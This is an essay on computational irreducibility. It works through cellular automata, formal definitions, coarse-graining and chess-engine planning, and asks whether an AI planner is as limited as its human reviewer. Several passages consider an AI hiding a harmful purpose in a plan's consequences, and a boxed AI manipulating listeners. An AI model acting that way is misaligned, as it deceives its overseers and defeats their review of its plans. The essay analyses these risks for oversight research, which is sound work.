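# Does computational irreducibility limit an AI planner as much as its human reviewer?

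## What computational irreducibility is

A process is computationally irreducible if no program can compute its later states substantially faster than full simulation, which means computing every step of the process, at the level of its basic rule, up to the time of interest. The physicist and software developer Stephen Wolfram proposed the idea in the 1980s, after studying the behaviour of very simple programs, and conjectured that most processes with complicated behaviour are irreducible. Irreducibility matters to anyone who chooses an action for its consequences and to anyone who must approve that choice beforehand, because both want to know the consequences in advance.

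### Two cellular automata worked by hand

The standard examples are cellular automata. The simplest kind is a row of cells, each holding a 0 or a 1, with a fixed rule that determines each cell's next value from its current value and those of its two immediate neighbours. Three cells can form eight different patterns, and a rule assigns a 0 or a 1 to each pattern, so there are 2^8 = 256 such rules, each identified by a number.

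Under Rule 30, the new value of a cell is left XOR (centre OR right). OR gives 1 if at least one of its two inputs is 1, and XOR gives 1 if exactly one of them is. Start with a single 1 in an endless row of 0s. For the cell just left of the 1, the left, centre and right values are 0, 0, 1, so it becomes 0 XOR (0 OR 1) = 1. For the middle cell they are 0, 1, 0, so it becomes 0 XOR (1 OR 0) = 1. For the cell on the right they are 1, 0, 0, so it becomes 1 XOR (0 OR 0) = 1. The next row is therefore 111, and the same arithmetic gives 11001 and then 1101111. Rule 90 is simpler because the new value is left XOR right, which doesn't depend on the cell's own current value.

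| Step | Rule 30 | Rule 90 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 111 | 101 |
| 2 | 11001 | 10001 |
| 3 | 1101111 | 1010101 |
| 4 | 110010001 | 100000001 |

The pattern widens by one cell on each side at every step, so computing row n by running the rule step by step takes about n² cell updates, or about a million for the thousandth row. Nobody knows a substantially better way to compute a row of Rule 30.

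Rule 90 has a shortcut that takes only a little algebra to find. After two steps, a cell's value is the XOR of its neighbours' values after one step. The left neighbour's value after one step is the XOR of the starting values of the cell itself and the cell two places to its left. The right neighbour's is the XOR of the starting values of the cell itself and the cell two places to its right. The cell's own starting value therefore appears twice and cancels, since any value XOR itself is 0. This leaves Rule 90 again, but applied to the cells two places away on either side. The same cancellation turns the two-step rule into a four-step rule with a distance of four, and so on, so after 2^k steps a cell's value is the XOR of the starting values of the cells 2^k places to its left and right. Since 1,000 is 512 + 256 + 128 + 64 + 32 + 8, six such jumps reach the thousandth row.

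The OR in Rule 30 prevents the cancellation. Wolfram (2019), in *Announcing the Rule 30 Prizes*, writes the rule in arithmetic modulo 2 as p + q + r + qr, where p, q and r are the three cells, and attributes all the difficulty to the product qr. Without it the rule would be Rule 150, which has shortcuts much like those of Rule 90. In the column next to Rule 150's centre, for example, the value at step n depends only on whether the binary form of n ends in an even or an odd number of zeros. With the product included, the formula grows longer from one step to two and again from two to three, and Wolfram sees no sign that the formulas ever simplify. Condrey (2026), in *Finite Configurations Cannot Generate a Constant Trace in Rule 30*, compares Rule 30 with Rule 90, starting both from a 0 between two 1s. Under Rule 90 the two sides mirror each other and the centre cell stays 0 forever, while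 under Rule 30 it turns to 1 at the third step.

### A formal definition

Wolfram says informally that for many systems there is "no way to significantly reduce the amount of computational work" needed to determine their behaviour. People often also take this to mean that the only way to reach the nth state is to compute the n − 1 states before it.

Zwirn and Delahaye (2011), in *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility*, object that the gloss is too restrictive if taken literally. A program could compute a slightly altered version of every row of an automaton, say with one cell flipped, and restore the flipped cell only at the end. It would never pass through the automaton's own states, so under the literal wording it would count as a way around them, even though it saves no work. Similar tricks exist for any process, so no process would be irreducible under that wording.

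Their repair begins with programs that, given n, simulate an automaton step by step, writing out its rows in order until they reach row n. Let T(n) be the running time of the best such program, meaning one that no other step-by-step program beats by more than a constant factor. A program approximates this simulation if, on its way to row n, it writes down one piece of data for each earlier row, in order, and a single fixed decoder can recover each row from its piece. The decoding time must become negligible compared with T(n)/n, the average time per step. An automaton is computationally irreducible if every program that computes row n for any given n is an approximation in this sense.

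From this definition, Zwirn and Delahaye prove the intuitive result that no program for an irreducible automaton is faster than the simulation by more than a constant factor. Any program that computes the rows can be extended to run the decoder each time a piece of data appears. The roughly n decodings each take negligible time compared with T(n)/n, so their total is negligible compared with T(n). The extended program writes out all the true rows in order, so it is a step-by-step simulation and must take time of the order of T(n). Since the decodings add so little, the original program must also take time of that order.

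Theorems about irreducibility do not rule out constant-factor speedups, such as running Rule 30 ten times as fast on a computer that is ten times as fast. The definition also concerns only programs that work for every n. For one particular n, as Zwirn and Delahaye note, the fastest program is always the one that prints an answer already stored in it.

Two years later, Zwirn (2013), in *Computational Irreducibility and Computational Analogy*, distinguished two requirements within the notion. The speed requirement is that nobody can reach the nth state in less time than it takes to compute all the states in turn. The path requirement, which is stronger, is that nobody can reach the nth state without computing the earlier ones. For example, computing n! seems to take n multiplications in any case, but a program can do them in any order and so need not compute the smaller factorials along the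 way. Only speed matters for planning, because a forecast's usefulness depends on whether it arrives before the event, not on which states the program computed. The relevant sense of irreducibility is therefore the one in the opening definition, that no substantially faster computation exists.

### What mathematicians know about Rule 30

Zwirn and Delahaye proved what follows if an automaton is irreducible, but they did not prove that any particular automaton is irreducible. They list Rule 30 as a possible candidate and describe proving irreducibility for any explicit case as an open problem.

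In October 2019, Wolfram offered $10,000 for the answer to each of three questions about Rule 30, Silicon UK reported. All three concern the centre column, the sequence read downwards from the initial 1, which begins 1, 1, 0, 1, 1. The questions are whether the column ever becomes periodic, whether 0 and 1 occur equally often in the long run, and whether finding the nth cell takes computational effort at least proportional to n. The column does not become periodic within the first billion steps, and 500,025,038 of its first billion cells are 1s. Wolfram ran many statistical tests for randomness and found no significant deviation, and a neural network also failed to find a pattern. Still, he writes only that he "strongly" suspects Rule 30 is irreducible. As a reason for caution, he gives the example of a four-colour rule whose centre column looks random for about 250 steps and then stays at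 one value for at least a million more.

The prize question about effort comes closest to irreducibility, but it tests for it only loosely. Running the rule directly takes about n² updates, while the question asks only whether the effort can fall below n. A method that took n^1.5 steps would reach the millionth cell a thousand times faster than running the rule. That would be a shortcut by any practical standard, but it would still be consistent with Wolfram's conjecture. He expects that some saving below n² is possible, though he knows of no method that lowers the exponent.

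Mathematicians still treated the prize questions as open in September 2026. Condrey proved that month that no column of Rule 30 ever becomes constant if the starting row contains a finite, nonzero number of 1s. This rules out the simplest shortcut. If a column settled into a cycle, one could find its nth cell from the remainder when n is divided by the cycle's length, and a constant column is a cycle of length one. No proof yet rules out a cycle of any longer length. *Diagonal Periods and Newton Supports of Rules 30, 86 and 135* (2026) uses the first 131,072 cells of the centre column to show that any finite-state machine that generates the column by reading the binary digits of n, last digit first, needs at least 8,191 internal states. By comparison, the column of Rule 150 can be generated by counting the final zeros of n, which takes only a handful of states. The paper states that its results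 do not settle the prize questions.

A formula that is fast to use can also take a lot of work to find. *Diagonal Bases and Diagonal Periods of Elementary Cellular Automata* (2026) describes representations of a rule's pattern that let one read off cells quickly once someone has supplied them. Producing a representation is a separate problem, and the paper gives no lower bound on the effort of computing a centre cell. Any statement that no proof exists in either direction should be dated, since The Week's *What does AI’s proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?* describes a run of announced AI-assisted solutions to problems that had been open for decades.

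Where irreducibility has not been proved, it may be a fact about the people studying a process rather than about the process itself. Zenil, Soler-Toscano and Joosten (2011) lean towards this view in *Empirical Encounters with Computational Irreducibility and Unpredictability*. They worked with Turing machines, idealised computers that read and write symbols on a tape one cell at a time, and ran every machine of one type with two or three internal states on 21 different inputs, for up to 1,000 steps each. When a machine had not finished on an input, they used a program that guesses number sequences to predict the missing output from the machine's outputs on other inputs. Given 3, 6, 9, 12, a gap, and 18, it filled in 15. A correct guess gives the answer without completing the run, while a wrong or missing guess proves only that this particular program failed to find the pattern. The evidence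 for Rule 30's irreducibility so far consists of many similar failures to find a shortcut.

### Chaos, undecidability and incompressibility

Irreducibility is different from chaos, though the two are often confused. In a chaotic system such as the weather, a tiny error in measuring the starting state grows until it ruins the forecast. When Rule 30 starts from a single 1, the start is known exactly, so the only difficulty in predicting it is the amount of computation required. A system can also be sensitive to its starting state and still have a shortcut. Condrey's first lemma shows that if one cell of the starting row is flipped in either Rule 30 or Rule 90, the right-hand edge of the disturbance moves outwards by one cell per step and never dies away. Yet a person with the exact starting row can jump to the thousandth row of Rule 90 in six moves.

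Undecidability is a different limit from irreducibility. A question is undecidable if no algorithm answers every case of it correctly. The classic example is the halting problem, because no algorithm can determine, for every Turing machine, whether it will ever stop. This limits what can be known about an unbounded future, however much time is available. An irreducible process, by contrast, may be entirely predictable given enough time. For example, anyone can find the millionth row of Rule 30 by running it for a million steps.

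A machine's run can also have shortcuts even when nobody knows whether the machine ever halts. *ИИ Google DeepMind самостоятельно вывел и доказал математические закономерности*, an October 2026 article on the Russian technology site iXBT, describes a system that researchers at Google DeepMind and the University of Cambridge built on the Gemini language model. The system found compact rules for 11 small Turing machines and proved them correct in Lean 4, a program that checks formal proofs. Each rule is a shortcut that covers many steps of a machine's run at once, but whether the 11 machines ever halt is still unknown.

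There is a genuine link between the subjects, through universality. Rule 110, another of the 256 rules, is universal: with a suitable starting row it can carry out any computation that a Turing machine can, and it follows that some questions about its infinite future are undecidable. But universality, as Wolfram stresses, only says that suitable starting rows exist. It gives no information about one particular starting row, or about how long a particular result takes to compute. (For Rule 30 nobody has proved even universality.)

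Much of the argument about planning depends on incompressibility. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length of the shortest program that prints it, and a string is incompressible if that program is about as long as the string itself. Almost all strings are incompressible. Fewer than one in a thousand can be printed by a program more than ten bits shorter than the string. The centre column of Rule 30 is compressible, although it looked random in every test that Wolfram applied. Its first billion cells can be printed by a one-line program that contains the rule, the single 1 it starts from and the number one billion.

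The shortest program for a billion tosses of a fair coin almost certainly has to contain the whole list, which is then easy to print. The Rule 30 program is tiny, but with the direct method it needs about 10^18 cell updates to produce the column. The computer scientist Charles Bennett defined the logical depth of a string as, roughly, the time its shortest program takes to produce it. By this definition the column is apparently deep, unlike the coin tosses. Zwirn and Delahaye considered defining irreducibility by depth but decided against it. A process that outputs only yes or no at each step never produces a deep state, because a single bit is always quick to print, yet working out the bit at step n might still take the full run. Irreducibility is therefore a property of the whole succession of states rather than of any single state.

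The description length of a rule or model is the number of bits needed to write it down. Something is compressible if it has a description much shorter than some other stated thing, so a claim of compressibility is meaningless unless the comparison is stated. The centre column of Rule 30 is highly compressible compared with its own length, but predicting its cells can still take a lot of computation, because the size of a rule is separate from the work of running it. Someone can understand Rule 30 perfectly in a minute and be no nearer to knowing the column's billionth cell.

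### A planner, a reviewer and a traffic scheme

Suppose a city wants to reduce congestion in its centre. Its transport department considers closing the main street to cars, setting up a one-way loop, or only retiming the signals. It estimates how each scheme would affect journey times, accidents and trade, and recommends one. The department is the planner, a system that compares possible actions by their expected consequences and picks one. The city council, which must approve or reject the scheme before work starts, is the reviewer.

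To compare the schemes, the department needs a predictive model, which is any way to predict the results of a proposed change from the present traffic. The model may be a large program that follows individual cars, a spreadsheet, or the unwritten judgement of an engineer who has watched these junctions for twenty years. It doesn't have to be a separate object that someone could point to.

The scheme can be a fixed list of actions, such as closing the street in March and retiming the signals in April. It can also be a policy, a rule that gives an action for every situation, such as "lengthen the green light whenever more than twenty cars are waiting". A policy does not require a forecast of when the queues will form. The department may also have a value function, which scores a situation by how well things are likely to go from there. For example, an experienced controller can look at the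 streets at eight in the morning and estimate how much delay the rest of the day will bring without picturing each hour of it.

If the city's traffic is like Rule 30, each driver follows simple habits that would fit on a page, but the only way to find the exact state of the streets next spring is to simulate every driver, day by day, until then. A council with a two-page summary of the scheme clearly cannot work out what those streets will look like. It is less clear whether the department could have chosen the scheme for its effects on them, as it claims. Does the limit apply equally to planner and reviewer, so that the department could not have planned anything the council cannot foresee? And if the department does have a predictive model good enough to guide its choice, must that model be small enough for the council to review?

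## The argument that planner and reviewer face the same limit

If the department is as unable as the council to foresee next spring's streets, the council has less to fear from a scheme it cannot follow, because nobody can have chosen the scheme for effects that nobody could predict. The same reasoning applies to an AI that submits plans to people. It could hardly hide a harmful purpose in a plan's distant consequences if it could not work out those consequences itself. The argument has four steps:

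1. A planner that chooses a plan for its consequences must predict those consequences, both for that plan and for the alternatives it rejects.
2. If only full simulation predicts the consequences, each candidate plan costs one full run.
3. A planner that cannot afford the runs lacks the predictions, so it did not choose the plan for those consequences.
4. When a planner settles on a plan without the runs, therefore, either something cheaper than full simulation predicted whatever decided the choice, or the choice rested on something else, such as habit, imitation or luck.

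The reasoning is valid, but the condition in step 2 can fail even for an irreducible process. Because Rule 30's pattern widens at a steady rate, anyone can give the width of its thousandth row, 2,001 cells, without computing any of them. A planner that needed only the width would not have to run a simulation. The department wants to know about average delays and accidents, which may be predictable even if the exact position of every car is not.

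The two possibilities in step 4 can also be hard to tell apart. A department that closes its main street because a neighbouring city did so may simply be imitating. But if it has reason to think the two cities respond alike, it can use that resemblance to predict the effect of the closure with little computation.

### Wolfram's principle

In *Can AI Solve Science?* (2024), Wolfram argues that computational irreducibility limits people and AIs alike. He treats every process as a computation. A physical system computes its own behaviour by going through its steps, and anyone predicting the outcome has to compute as well. The predictor could systematically jump ahead only by performing more sophisticated computations than the system does. According to Wolfram's Principle of Computational Equivalence, neither people nor AIs can do this, because the computations of brains, AIs and natural systems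 are at most equivalent in sophistication.

The principle is an unproven general hypothesis about what kinds of computation a system can perform, not how fast it performs them. A person who updates one cell of Rule 30 per second would need more than eleven days without sleep to make the million or so updates that lead to the thousandth row. A computer that makes a billion updates per second would need a thousandth of a second. The two are equivalent under the principle, even though only the computer could finish in time for a council meeting.

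Wolfram tested what machine learning can add by training a neural network on 32 million examples of a cellular automaton's evolution, each 64 cells wide. The network had 59 layers and about 800,000 parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. It was given the top half of each pattern and had to predict the bottom half. It generally predicted the simple parts correctly but the complicated parts only roughly. More training improved the predictions, but by the end Wolfram doubted that further training would help much.

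A test of one network on one automaton can't show what other networks might learn. Wolfram notes that the network's error dropped suddenly at times during training, and he doesn't rule out further drops. The network also didn't save any computation. Running the rule on 64 cells for 64 steps takes 4,096 cell updates, while the network has to use its 800,000 parameters for every forecast. An AI that knows the rule can always get every cell right by running it, but then it has to do the full simulation.

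Wolfram explains the success of science by saying that every irreducible system also has "an infinite number of pockets of computational reducibility", or aspects one can predict with limited effort. The width of Rule 30's pattern is one example. A planner would have to find such a pocket to predict with less computation, and Wolfram expects AI to help people find some of them. But even infinitely many pockets may not include one that covers what the planner cares about. Knowing the width of every row of Rule 30 does not help predict the billionth cell of the centre column.

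### The limit that mathematicians have proved

Part of the shared limit has a proof. A universal machine can run any program, as an ordinary computer can with enough memory. Zwirn and Delahaye show from standard results that no method that works for every program and input can deliver results more than about log² n times faster than a universal machine, where n is the length of the input.

Their proof uses the time hierarchy theorem, which states that machines given enough extra time can solve strictly more problems. For Turing machines with two tapes, multiplying the time allowance by slightly more than log n is enough. So there is a problem that some program solves in slightly more than n² log n steps but no program solves in n² steps. A universal machine runs this program slower by at most another factor of about log n, so it needs at most slightly more than n² log² n steps. A fast-forward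 that removed the whole extra factor of slightly more than log² n would solve the problem in n² steps, which the theorem rules out.

For an input of n = 1 million bits, log₂ n is about 20 and its square is about 400. If the universal machine takes n² steps, or a trillion, the best possible fast-forward still needs about 2.5 billion steps, ignoring constant factors. The result holds for any program, whether a person carries it out on paper or an AI runs it in a data centre.

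A different machine design can speed up a computation, within limits. To decide whether a string of length n reads the same in both directions, a Turing machine with one tape needs about n² steps, while a machine with two tapes needs only about n. Zwirn and Delahaye cite a theorem that adding tapes can reduce the running time to its square root at best. They also cite the linear speed-up theorem, which says that a suitably enlarged machine can cut the running time by any constant factor, apart from roughly the time it takes to read the input. One planner can therefore be a million times faster than another without contradicting any of these theorems.

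Also, the proof only rules out a shortcut that works for every program. Particular programs can still have shortcuts of their own, as Rule 90 does, and no theorem rules one out for city traffic. The proof therefore supports step 2 only for a planner that must handle every possible process, which no real planner has to do.

### What full simulation would cost

Suppose the department owns a simulator that runs 10,000 times faster than the city. A year has 525,600 minutes, so one simulated year takes about 53 minutes, and the department can test 27 schemes a day. If a scheme consists of 20 yes-or-no choices, such as whether to retime the signals at each of 20 junctions, there are 2^20 = 1,048,576 variants, and running them one after another takes about 105 years. A thousand simulators running in parallel would finish in 38 days, but ten more junctions would multiply the number of variants by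 1,024 and cancel that gain. If the results also depend on chance events such as the weather, each variant needs many runs.

The department could run just 27 variants and recommend the best, but it would then be choosing by consequences only among those 27. If it drew them at random, the winner would on average rank about 37,000th out of the 1,048,576, and the chance that the best variant was among them would be about 1 in 39,000. A department that regularly does much better than this has some way of finding good candidates before it simulates any, perhaps an engineer's experience or a rough formula.

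The department could also choose its runs more carefully. If the junctions did not affect one another, 21 runs would be enough: one with the present signals and one for each junction with only that junction changed. The department could then add up the separate effects to forecast any of the million variants it never ran. But assuming that effects add up is itself a predictive model that needs little computation, and it fails if retiming one junction only moves the queue to the next.

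An outsider can therefore learn something about a planner without looking inside it, by comparing the quality of its plans with the number of full simulations it had enough compute to run. The more the plans surpass what those simulations alone could produce, the more the planner must have relied on a predictor that uses less compute, unless it was lucky.

### Where the symmetry breaks

Even if every forecast did require a full simulation, the planner and the reviewer would not be in the same position. The department can run 27 simulations a day, while no councillor could work through even one by hand. But the department can report the results, and irreducibility makes a result harder to find without making it longer to write down. Wolfram's count of the 1s among the first billion cells of Rule 30's centre column is an example. A person using the direct method at one cell update per second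 would need about 30 billion years to obtain it, but anyone can read the nine-digit answer in a few seconds.

The council, likewise, can read that closing the street will add four minutes to the average journey, but it needs a reason to believe the number. Cryptographic methods can confirm that a computer ran a program correctly, but not that the program describes the city. The council also has to ask about the right things. If the closure delays ambulances and the department reports only the average journey time, the report can be accurate and still mislead. But the simulated year includes the ambulances, so the department can answer a question about them from the record of that run.

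The council also has less to compute than the department. The department had to find one scheme among many, while the council only has to judge that scheme, perhaps against leaving the streets as they are. With the same simulator, the council would need two runs, which would take less than two hours. Trying every variant would take 105 years.

Wolfram told Mangu-Ward (2024), in *Stephen Wolfram on the Powerful Unpredictability of AI*, that if people restrict an AI to actions they can predict, "it can't do very much". He was talking about predicting the AI's own actions. A council can review a department's finished scheme without having predicted it. The trade-off Wolfram describes is therefore milder for an AI that must submit its plans for approval than for one that acts without asking.

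### The dispute over superintelligence

The same argument comes up in debates about how powerful AI could become. The investor Martin Casado takes an extreme position in remarks that Shapira discusses in *This Aged Well*: "The only way to simulate the universe is to be the universe." This may be true of an exact simulation, but planners rarely need one. Weather forecasters predict the next few days fairly well with computers far smaller than the atmosphere.

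Heninger and Johnson (2023) make a more careful case in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, from AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI. They define a superintelligence as something with arbitrarily high cognitive ability, or arbitrarily large computing power and memory, that still obeys the laws of physics. They argue that chaos limits what even a superintelligence can predict. In a chaotic system the obstacle is imperfect knowledge of the starting state, so a full simulation doesn't help, however little computing power it takes.

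*You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* (Heninger, 2023) calculates that the uncertainty about a pinball's position grows about fivefold each time the ball hits one of the disks on the table. Over 12 bounces, the uncertainty grows by a factor of about 244 million, enough to turn an error the size of an atom into one the size of a disk. Someone who measured the starting position a thousand times more precisely could predict only about four more bounces.

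In the version of *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* on the online forum LessWrong, Heninger draws a conclusion much like step 3: "If you cannot predict what will happen, you cannot plan a strategy" that works consistently. A commenter there replied that control usually means avoiding unpredictable situations. Good pinball players catch the ball on a flipper and aim it at a ramp that brings it back, so they seldom need to know how it would bounce among the disks. Similarly, a commenter on the forum's copy of *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* said that an AI asked for plans to solve a problem would come up with ones that do not rely on predicting unpredictable things.

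These replies are convincing against the claim that chaos makes planning impossible, but they include the concession that some plans are out of reach. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) describes stories in which an AI confined to a box says something that slightly changes a listener's tone of voice, setting off a sequence of events that no human could understand. To choose words that would bring about the final event, the AI would have to predict every event in the sequence. If human behaviour is chaotic enough, no amount of intelligence would make those predictions reliable. Heninger and Johnson think it likely that some important aspects of human behaviour are inherently unpredictable, which would make precise, long-term manipulation harder. They also say that how much chaos in the brain affects what people do is partly an open question.

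Averages often remain predictable in chaotic systems. Heninger and Johnson write that after about ten days, a weather simulation does worse than a guess from the location's historical climate data. Predicting from those data takes little computation and is good enough for deciding when to plant crops. But in some chaotic systems the averages themselves change unpredictably, or depend on exactly how the system started. If closing the main street could lead to either of two lasting traffic patterns, the department might be unable to forecast even the average delay.

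A similar dispute concerns computational complexity, the study of how the work needed to solve a problem grows with its size. In *Complexity no Bar to AI*, Gwern objects that people who conclude from the existence of hard problems that AI will be weak ignore additional resources, constant factors and the large returns that a small advantage in intelligence can bring. According to *10 quick takes about AGI*, complexity theory has no practical bearing on the limits of AI, because its results mainly concern fully general solutions as problems grow indefinitely. A LessWrong commenter on Gwern's essay disagreed with it, saying that complexity is still a decent guide to difficulty, particularly if one considers average cases and approximate answers instead of worst cases and exact ones.

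That standard suits planners better, since they rarely need an exact answer. Quantum chemistry shows how much easier an approximate answer can be to compute. A sodium atom and a chlorine atom have 28 electrons between them. Describing their joint quantum state on a coarse grid, with ten points in each of three directions, takes 1,000^28 = 10^84 numbers, more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Physicists therefore usually work with the density of the electrons, which depends on only three coordinates, and accept some error. Useful predictions can thus be possible even when the exact problem is intractable, and a better planner might find better approximations. But there may not be an approximation as accurate as a particular plan requires.

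In November 2024, Wolfram discussed AI risk for more than four hours with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has long warned that advanced AI could destroy humanity. The podcast's description, Machine Learning Street Talk's *Eliezer Yudkowsky and Stephen Wolfram on AI X-risk* (2024), presents Yudkowsky's case as one about the difficulty of giving AI the right goals, and reports that Wolfram questioned whether AI systems would necessarily pursue goals in the way Yudkowsky fears. New Savanna's *Yudkowsky + Wolfram on AI Risk [Machine Learning Street Talk]* (2024) notes that Wolfram remarked on irreducibility throughout, and that he considers himself to have long been used to computers smarter than he is. Another listener, commenting on *Thoughts after the Wolfram and Yudkowsky discussion*, thought, but was not sure, that Yudkowsky's argument did not depend on irreducibility at all.

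The listener is probably right. An AI only has to predict better than people to defeat them, just as a chess champion can beat an amateur without playing perfectly. A limit that applies to both planner and reviewer doesn't make them equally good at prediction. *Chaos Alone Is No Bar to Superintelligence* accepts that chaos limits prediction but denies that this would stop a superintelligence from outsmarting humanity. *The Structure of Opacity* (rfarell, 2025) rejects the idea that intelligence gives universal access to consequences, but still expects a superintelligence to be much better than people at finding structure and noticing which variables matter.

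### A cheaper predictor of unknown size

If a planner reliably brings about the consequences it aims for but could not have run the full simulations, it must have some way to predict what its choices depend on that takes less computation. The argument applies to people and AIs alike, but it doesn't establish how large the predictor is or whether people can read it. The department might rely on a rule of thumb that fits on a card, or on a trained network with billions of parameters, and either could take far less computation than simulating every driver for a year. In *Future of Science Technology QA LIVESTREAM May 15 2026 Transcript* (2026), Wolfram describes science as a bridge between everything that happens in the world and the "thin set of things that we can understand in our minds". A regularity that an AI can use for planning may lie outside that set.

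## How a planner can choose without simulating everything

A planner can avoid full simulation in at least four ways. It can predict only some features of the outcome, look a few steps ahead and score what it finds, correct its course as events unfold, or prefer plans whose results are easy to predict. Many planners combine these methods. A reviewer may see anything from a rule that anyone can verify to a single number.

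### Predicting only some features

Anyone can predict the width of Rule 30's pattern without running the rule, but few plans would depend on that width. In *Computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, Israeli and Goldenfeld searched all 256 rules for predictable features that are more informative.

Their method, coarse-graining, cuts the row into blocks of N cells and uses a projection, a table that replaces each possible block with a single coarse cell. They then look for a coarse rule for which projecting any starting row and running the coarse rule for one step gives the same result as running the original rule for N steps and then projecting. With such a rule, a planner that needs only the coarse cells can stop computing the original ones. Each coarse cell stands for N cells and each coarse step for N steps, so the work falls by a factor of about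 N², even if the coarse rule itself has to be run step by step.

Rule 146, for example, makes a cell 1 when the left, centre and right values are 001, 100 or 111. Its behaviour looks random, and Israeli and Goldenfeld consider it potentially irreducible. They grouped the cells into blocks of three, then replaced each 111 block with 1 and every other block with 0. The resulting coarse rule is Rule 128, under which a cell is 1 only if it and both its neighbours were 1 at the previous step. Every solid run of 1s therefore shrinks steadily from both ends.

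Working backwards shows why. Under Rule 146, two adjacent cells both become 1 only if the four cells that determine them are 1111 or 1001. Three adjacent cells all become 1 only if the five cells that determine them are 11111. A run of three or more 1s must therefore come from a run two cells longer. After 500 steps, three adjacent 1s can exist only where the starting row had 1,003 in a row. One can check for that by scanning the starting row once.

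The forecast is exact, but it helps only a planner whose goal depends on large solid blocks. In a random starting row, nine given cells have a 1 in 512 chance of all being 1s, so the coarse row is almost blank after one coarse step and stays that way, while the original row remains as complicated as ever.

Israeli and Goldenfeld found a coarse-graining for 240 of the 256 rules. The other 16 were Rules 30, 45, 106 and 154 and their variants with left and right or 0 and 1 swapped. *An Improved Algorithm for Coarse-Graining Cellular Automata* (Song and Grochow, 2020) later searched for coarse-grainings between any two of the 256 rules, using blocks of up to seven cells. Blocks of seven cells have about 3.4 × 10^38 possible projections, and trying them all at one per millisecond would take about 10^28 years. The program instead filled in each projection one block at a time and backtracked at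 the first contradiction. On a laptop, it found 56 new coarse-grainings, but none for the 16 rules.

The figure of 240 includes some trivial successes. Rule 110 can never produce the block 01010, so a projection that sends this block to 1 and all others to 0 gives a coarse row that is blank from the first coarse step. Israeli and Goldenfeld acknowledge that this forecast is trivial. They count Rule 110 as proven irreducible because it is universal, a looser standard than Zwirn and Delahaye's. People only suspect that their other examples, including Rule 146, are irreducible.

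A universal automaton with 14 cell states is a better example. In *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*, Israeli and Goldenfeld filled in the rule-table entries that its designers had left open, then reduced it to a coarse version with four states, in which cells never change. The four states track only three kinds of lasting structure. Anyone can therefore predict where those structures will be, even though no algorithm can answer every question about the automaton's long-run future.

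The same paper argues, mainly from numerical experiments, that almost every automaton has a coarse-graining at a large enough scale. In one experiment, the share of randomly chosen rules with at least one missing block, like 01010 under Rule 110, approached 100% as the blocks grew. But a missing block guarantees only the trivial kind of forecast, and Rule 30 has no missing blocks. Under Rule 30, the left cell in the previous row equals the new value XOR (centre OR right), so for any block one can choose the two rightmost cells that feed into it and work out the rest from right to left. Every block can therefore appear at any step.

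Rule 184 is the most suggestive case for the city's transport department. It is a crude model of one-lane traffic in which a car moves forward if the space ahead is empty and otherwise waits. Israeli and Goldenfeld grouped the road into pairs of cells and kept only the number of cars in each pair. The three resulting states correspond roughly to empty road, flowing traffic and jams, and later states can be computed from earlier ones without the cell-level detail. With blocks of ten cells, 21 coarse states replace 1,024 possible arrangements of cars. However, Rule 184 was never thought to be irreducible, and real traffic may not simplify as neatly.

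A planner that uses coarse-graining can give the reviewer two short tables, the projection and the coarse rule. For blocks of three cells, there are only 512 combinations of three neighbouring blocks to check. For blocks of seven, a computer can check a projection by testing about two million combinations, although finding that projection may require a long search. These checks can't establish whether the details that the projection discards matter, so the reviewer also has to judge that.

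### Searching a few steps and then scoring

The rules of chess are a perfect predictive model that fits on a page, but nobody can simulate every continuation. A game lasts about 80 half-moves (turns by one player), with about 35 legal moves at each, so it can go in roughly 35^80, or 10^123, ways. Complete tables of results exist only for endings with a handful of pieces. A computer can manage to look four half-moves ahead, which means considering 35^4, or about 1.5 million, sequences. A chess program therefore stops after some number of half-moves and applies a value function to the positions it has reached.

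Suppose White can play A or B. After A, Black has two replies, which leave White with winning chances of 70% and 40%. After B, Black's two replies leave White with 55% and 50%. Black will choose the reply that is worse for White, so A is worth 40% and B is worth 50%, and White plays B. The program repeats this calculation at every level of its search, working backwards from the deepest positions.

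The method fails when the value function is inaccurate for the positions where the search stops. If the search ends just after White's queen has captured a pawn, a value function that only counts pieces will score the position as a gain for White, even if Black can take the queen on the next move.

DeepMind's AlphaZero learned its value function by playing against itself, but its developers supplied the rules of the game. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) describes its successor, MuZero, which had to learn a predictive model as well as a value function. One part of MuZero turns the current board or screen into a list of numbers, called a hidden state. A second takes a hidden state and a possible action and computes the next hidden state and any immediate reward. A third uses a hidden state to estimate how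 well the game will go and which moves look promising.

To choose a move in a board game, MuZero follows 800 paths through such hidden states. The paper calls these paths simulations, but they normally end in a value estimate long before the game is over. Training adjusts all three parts to match only rewards, values and good moves, so a hidden state need not contain enough information to reconstruct the board. Even so, MuZero matched AlphaZero's superhuman play in Go, chess and shogi.

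A model trained this way can be adequate for choosing actions and wrong about much else. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes how Grimm and colleagues made this idea precise in 2020. They fix a set of policies and a set of value functions and accept any model that gives the same results as the real world when a planner uses it to evaluate those policies. A small model may be enough if the sets are small. As the sets grow, fewer models qualify, until only the true one is left. Another theorem shows that agents able to achieve a wide enough range of goals must contain a model of their world. *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, 2023) found that MuZero's model poorly evaluates policies unlike those it was trained on, which limits how much further planning can improve its play.

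In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) tested how well a program could play chess using a value function without search. They took 10 million human games from Lichess and used the chess engine Stockfish 16 to estimate the winning chances after every legal move, which gave 15.3 billion estimates. They then trained a 270-million-parameter network to reproduce them. To play, the program scores each legal move with the network and picks the best. It reached a rating of 2895 in fast games against people, which is grandmaster level, and solved 95.4% of 10,000 chess puzzles. Memorisation cannot explain this, because only 1.33% of the puzzle positions were in its training data.

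The program doesn't search while it plays, but the training data took the equivalent of 8,864 days of Stockfish's computing time. Much of the work of prediction had simply been done in advance. Search during play still helps, as the ratings from a tournament that Ruoss and colleagues ran between programs show:

| Program | Rating without search | Rating with search |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero (value network; 400 paths per move with search) | 1992 | 2470 |
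| Leela Chess Zero (value network; 400 paths per move with search) | 2418 | 2858 |
| Ruoss and colleagues' largest network | 2299 | not tested |
| Stockfish 16 (1.5 seconds per position) | not tested | 2935 |

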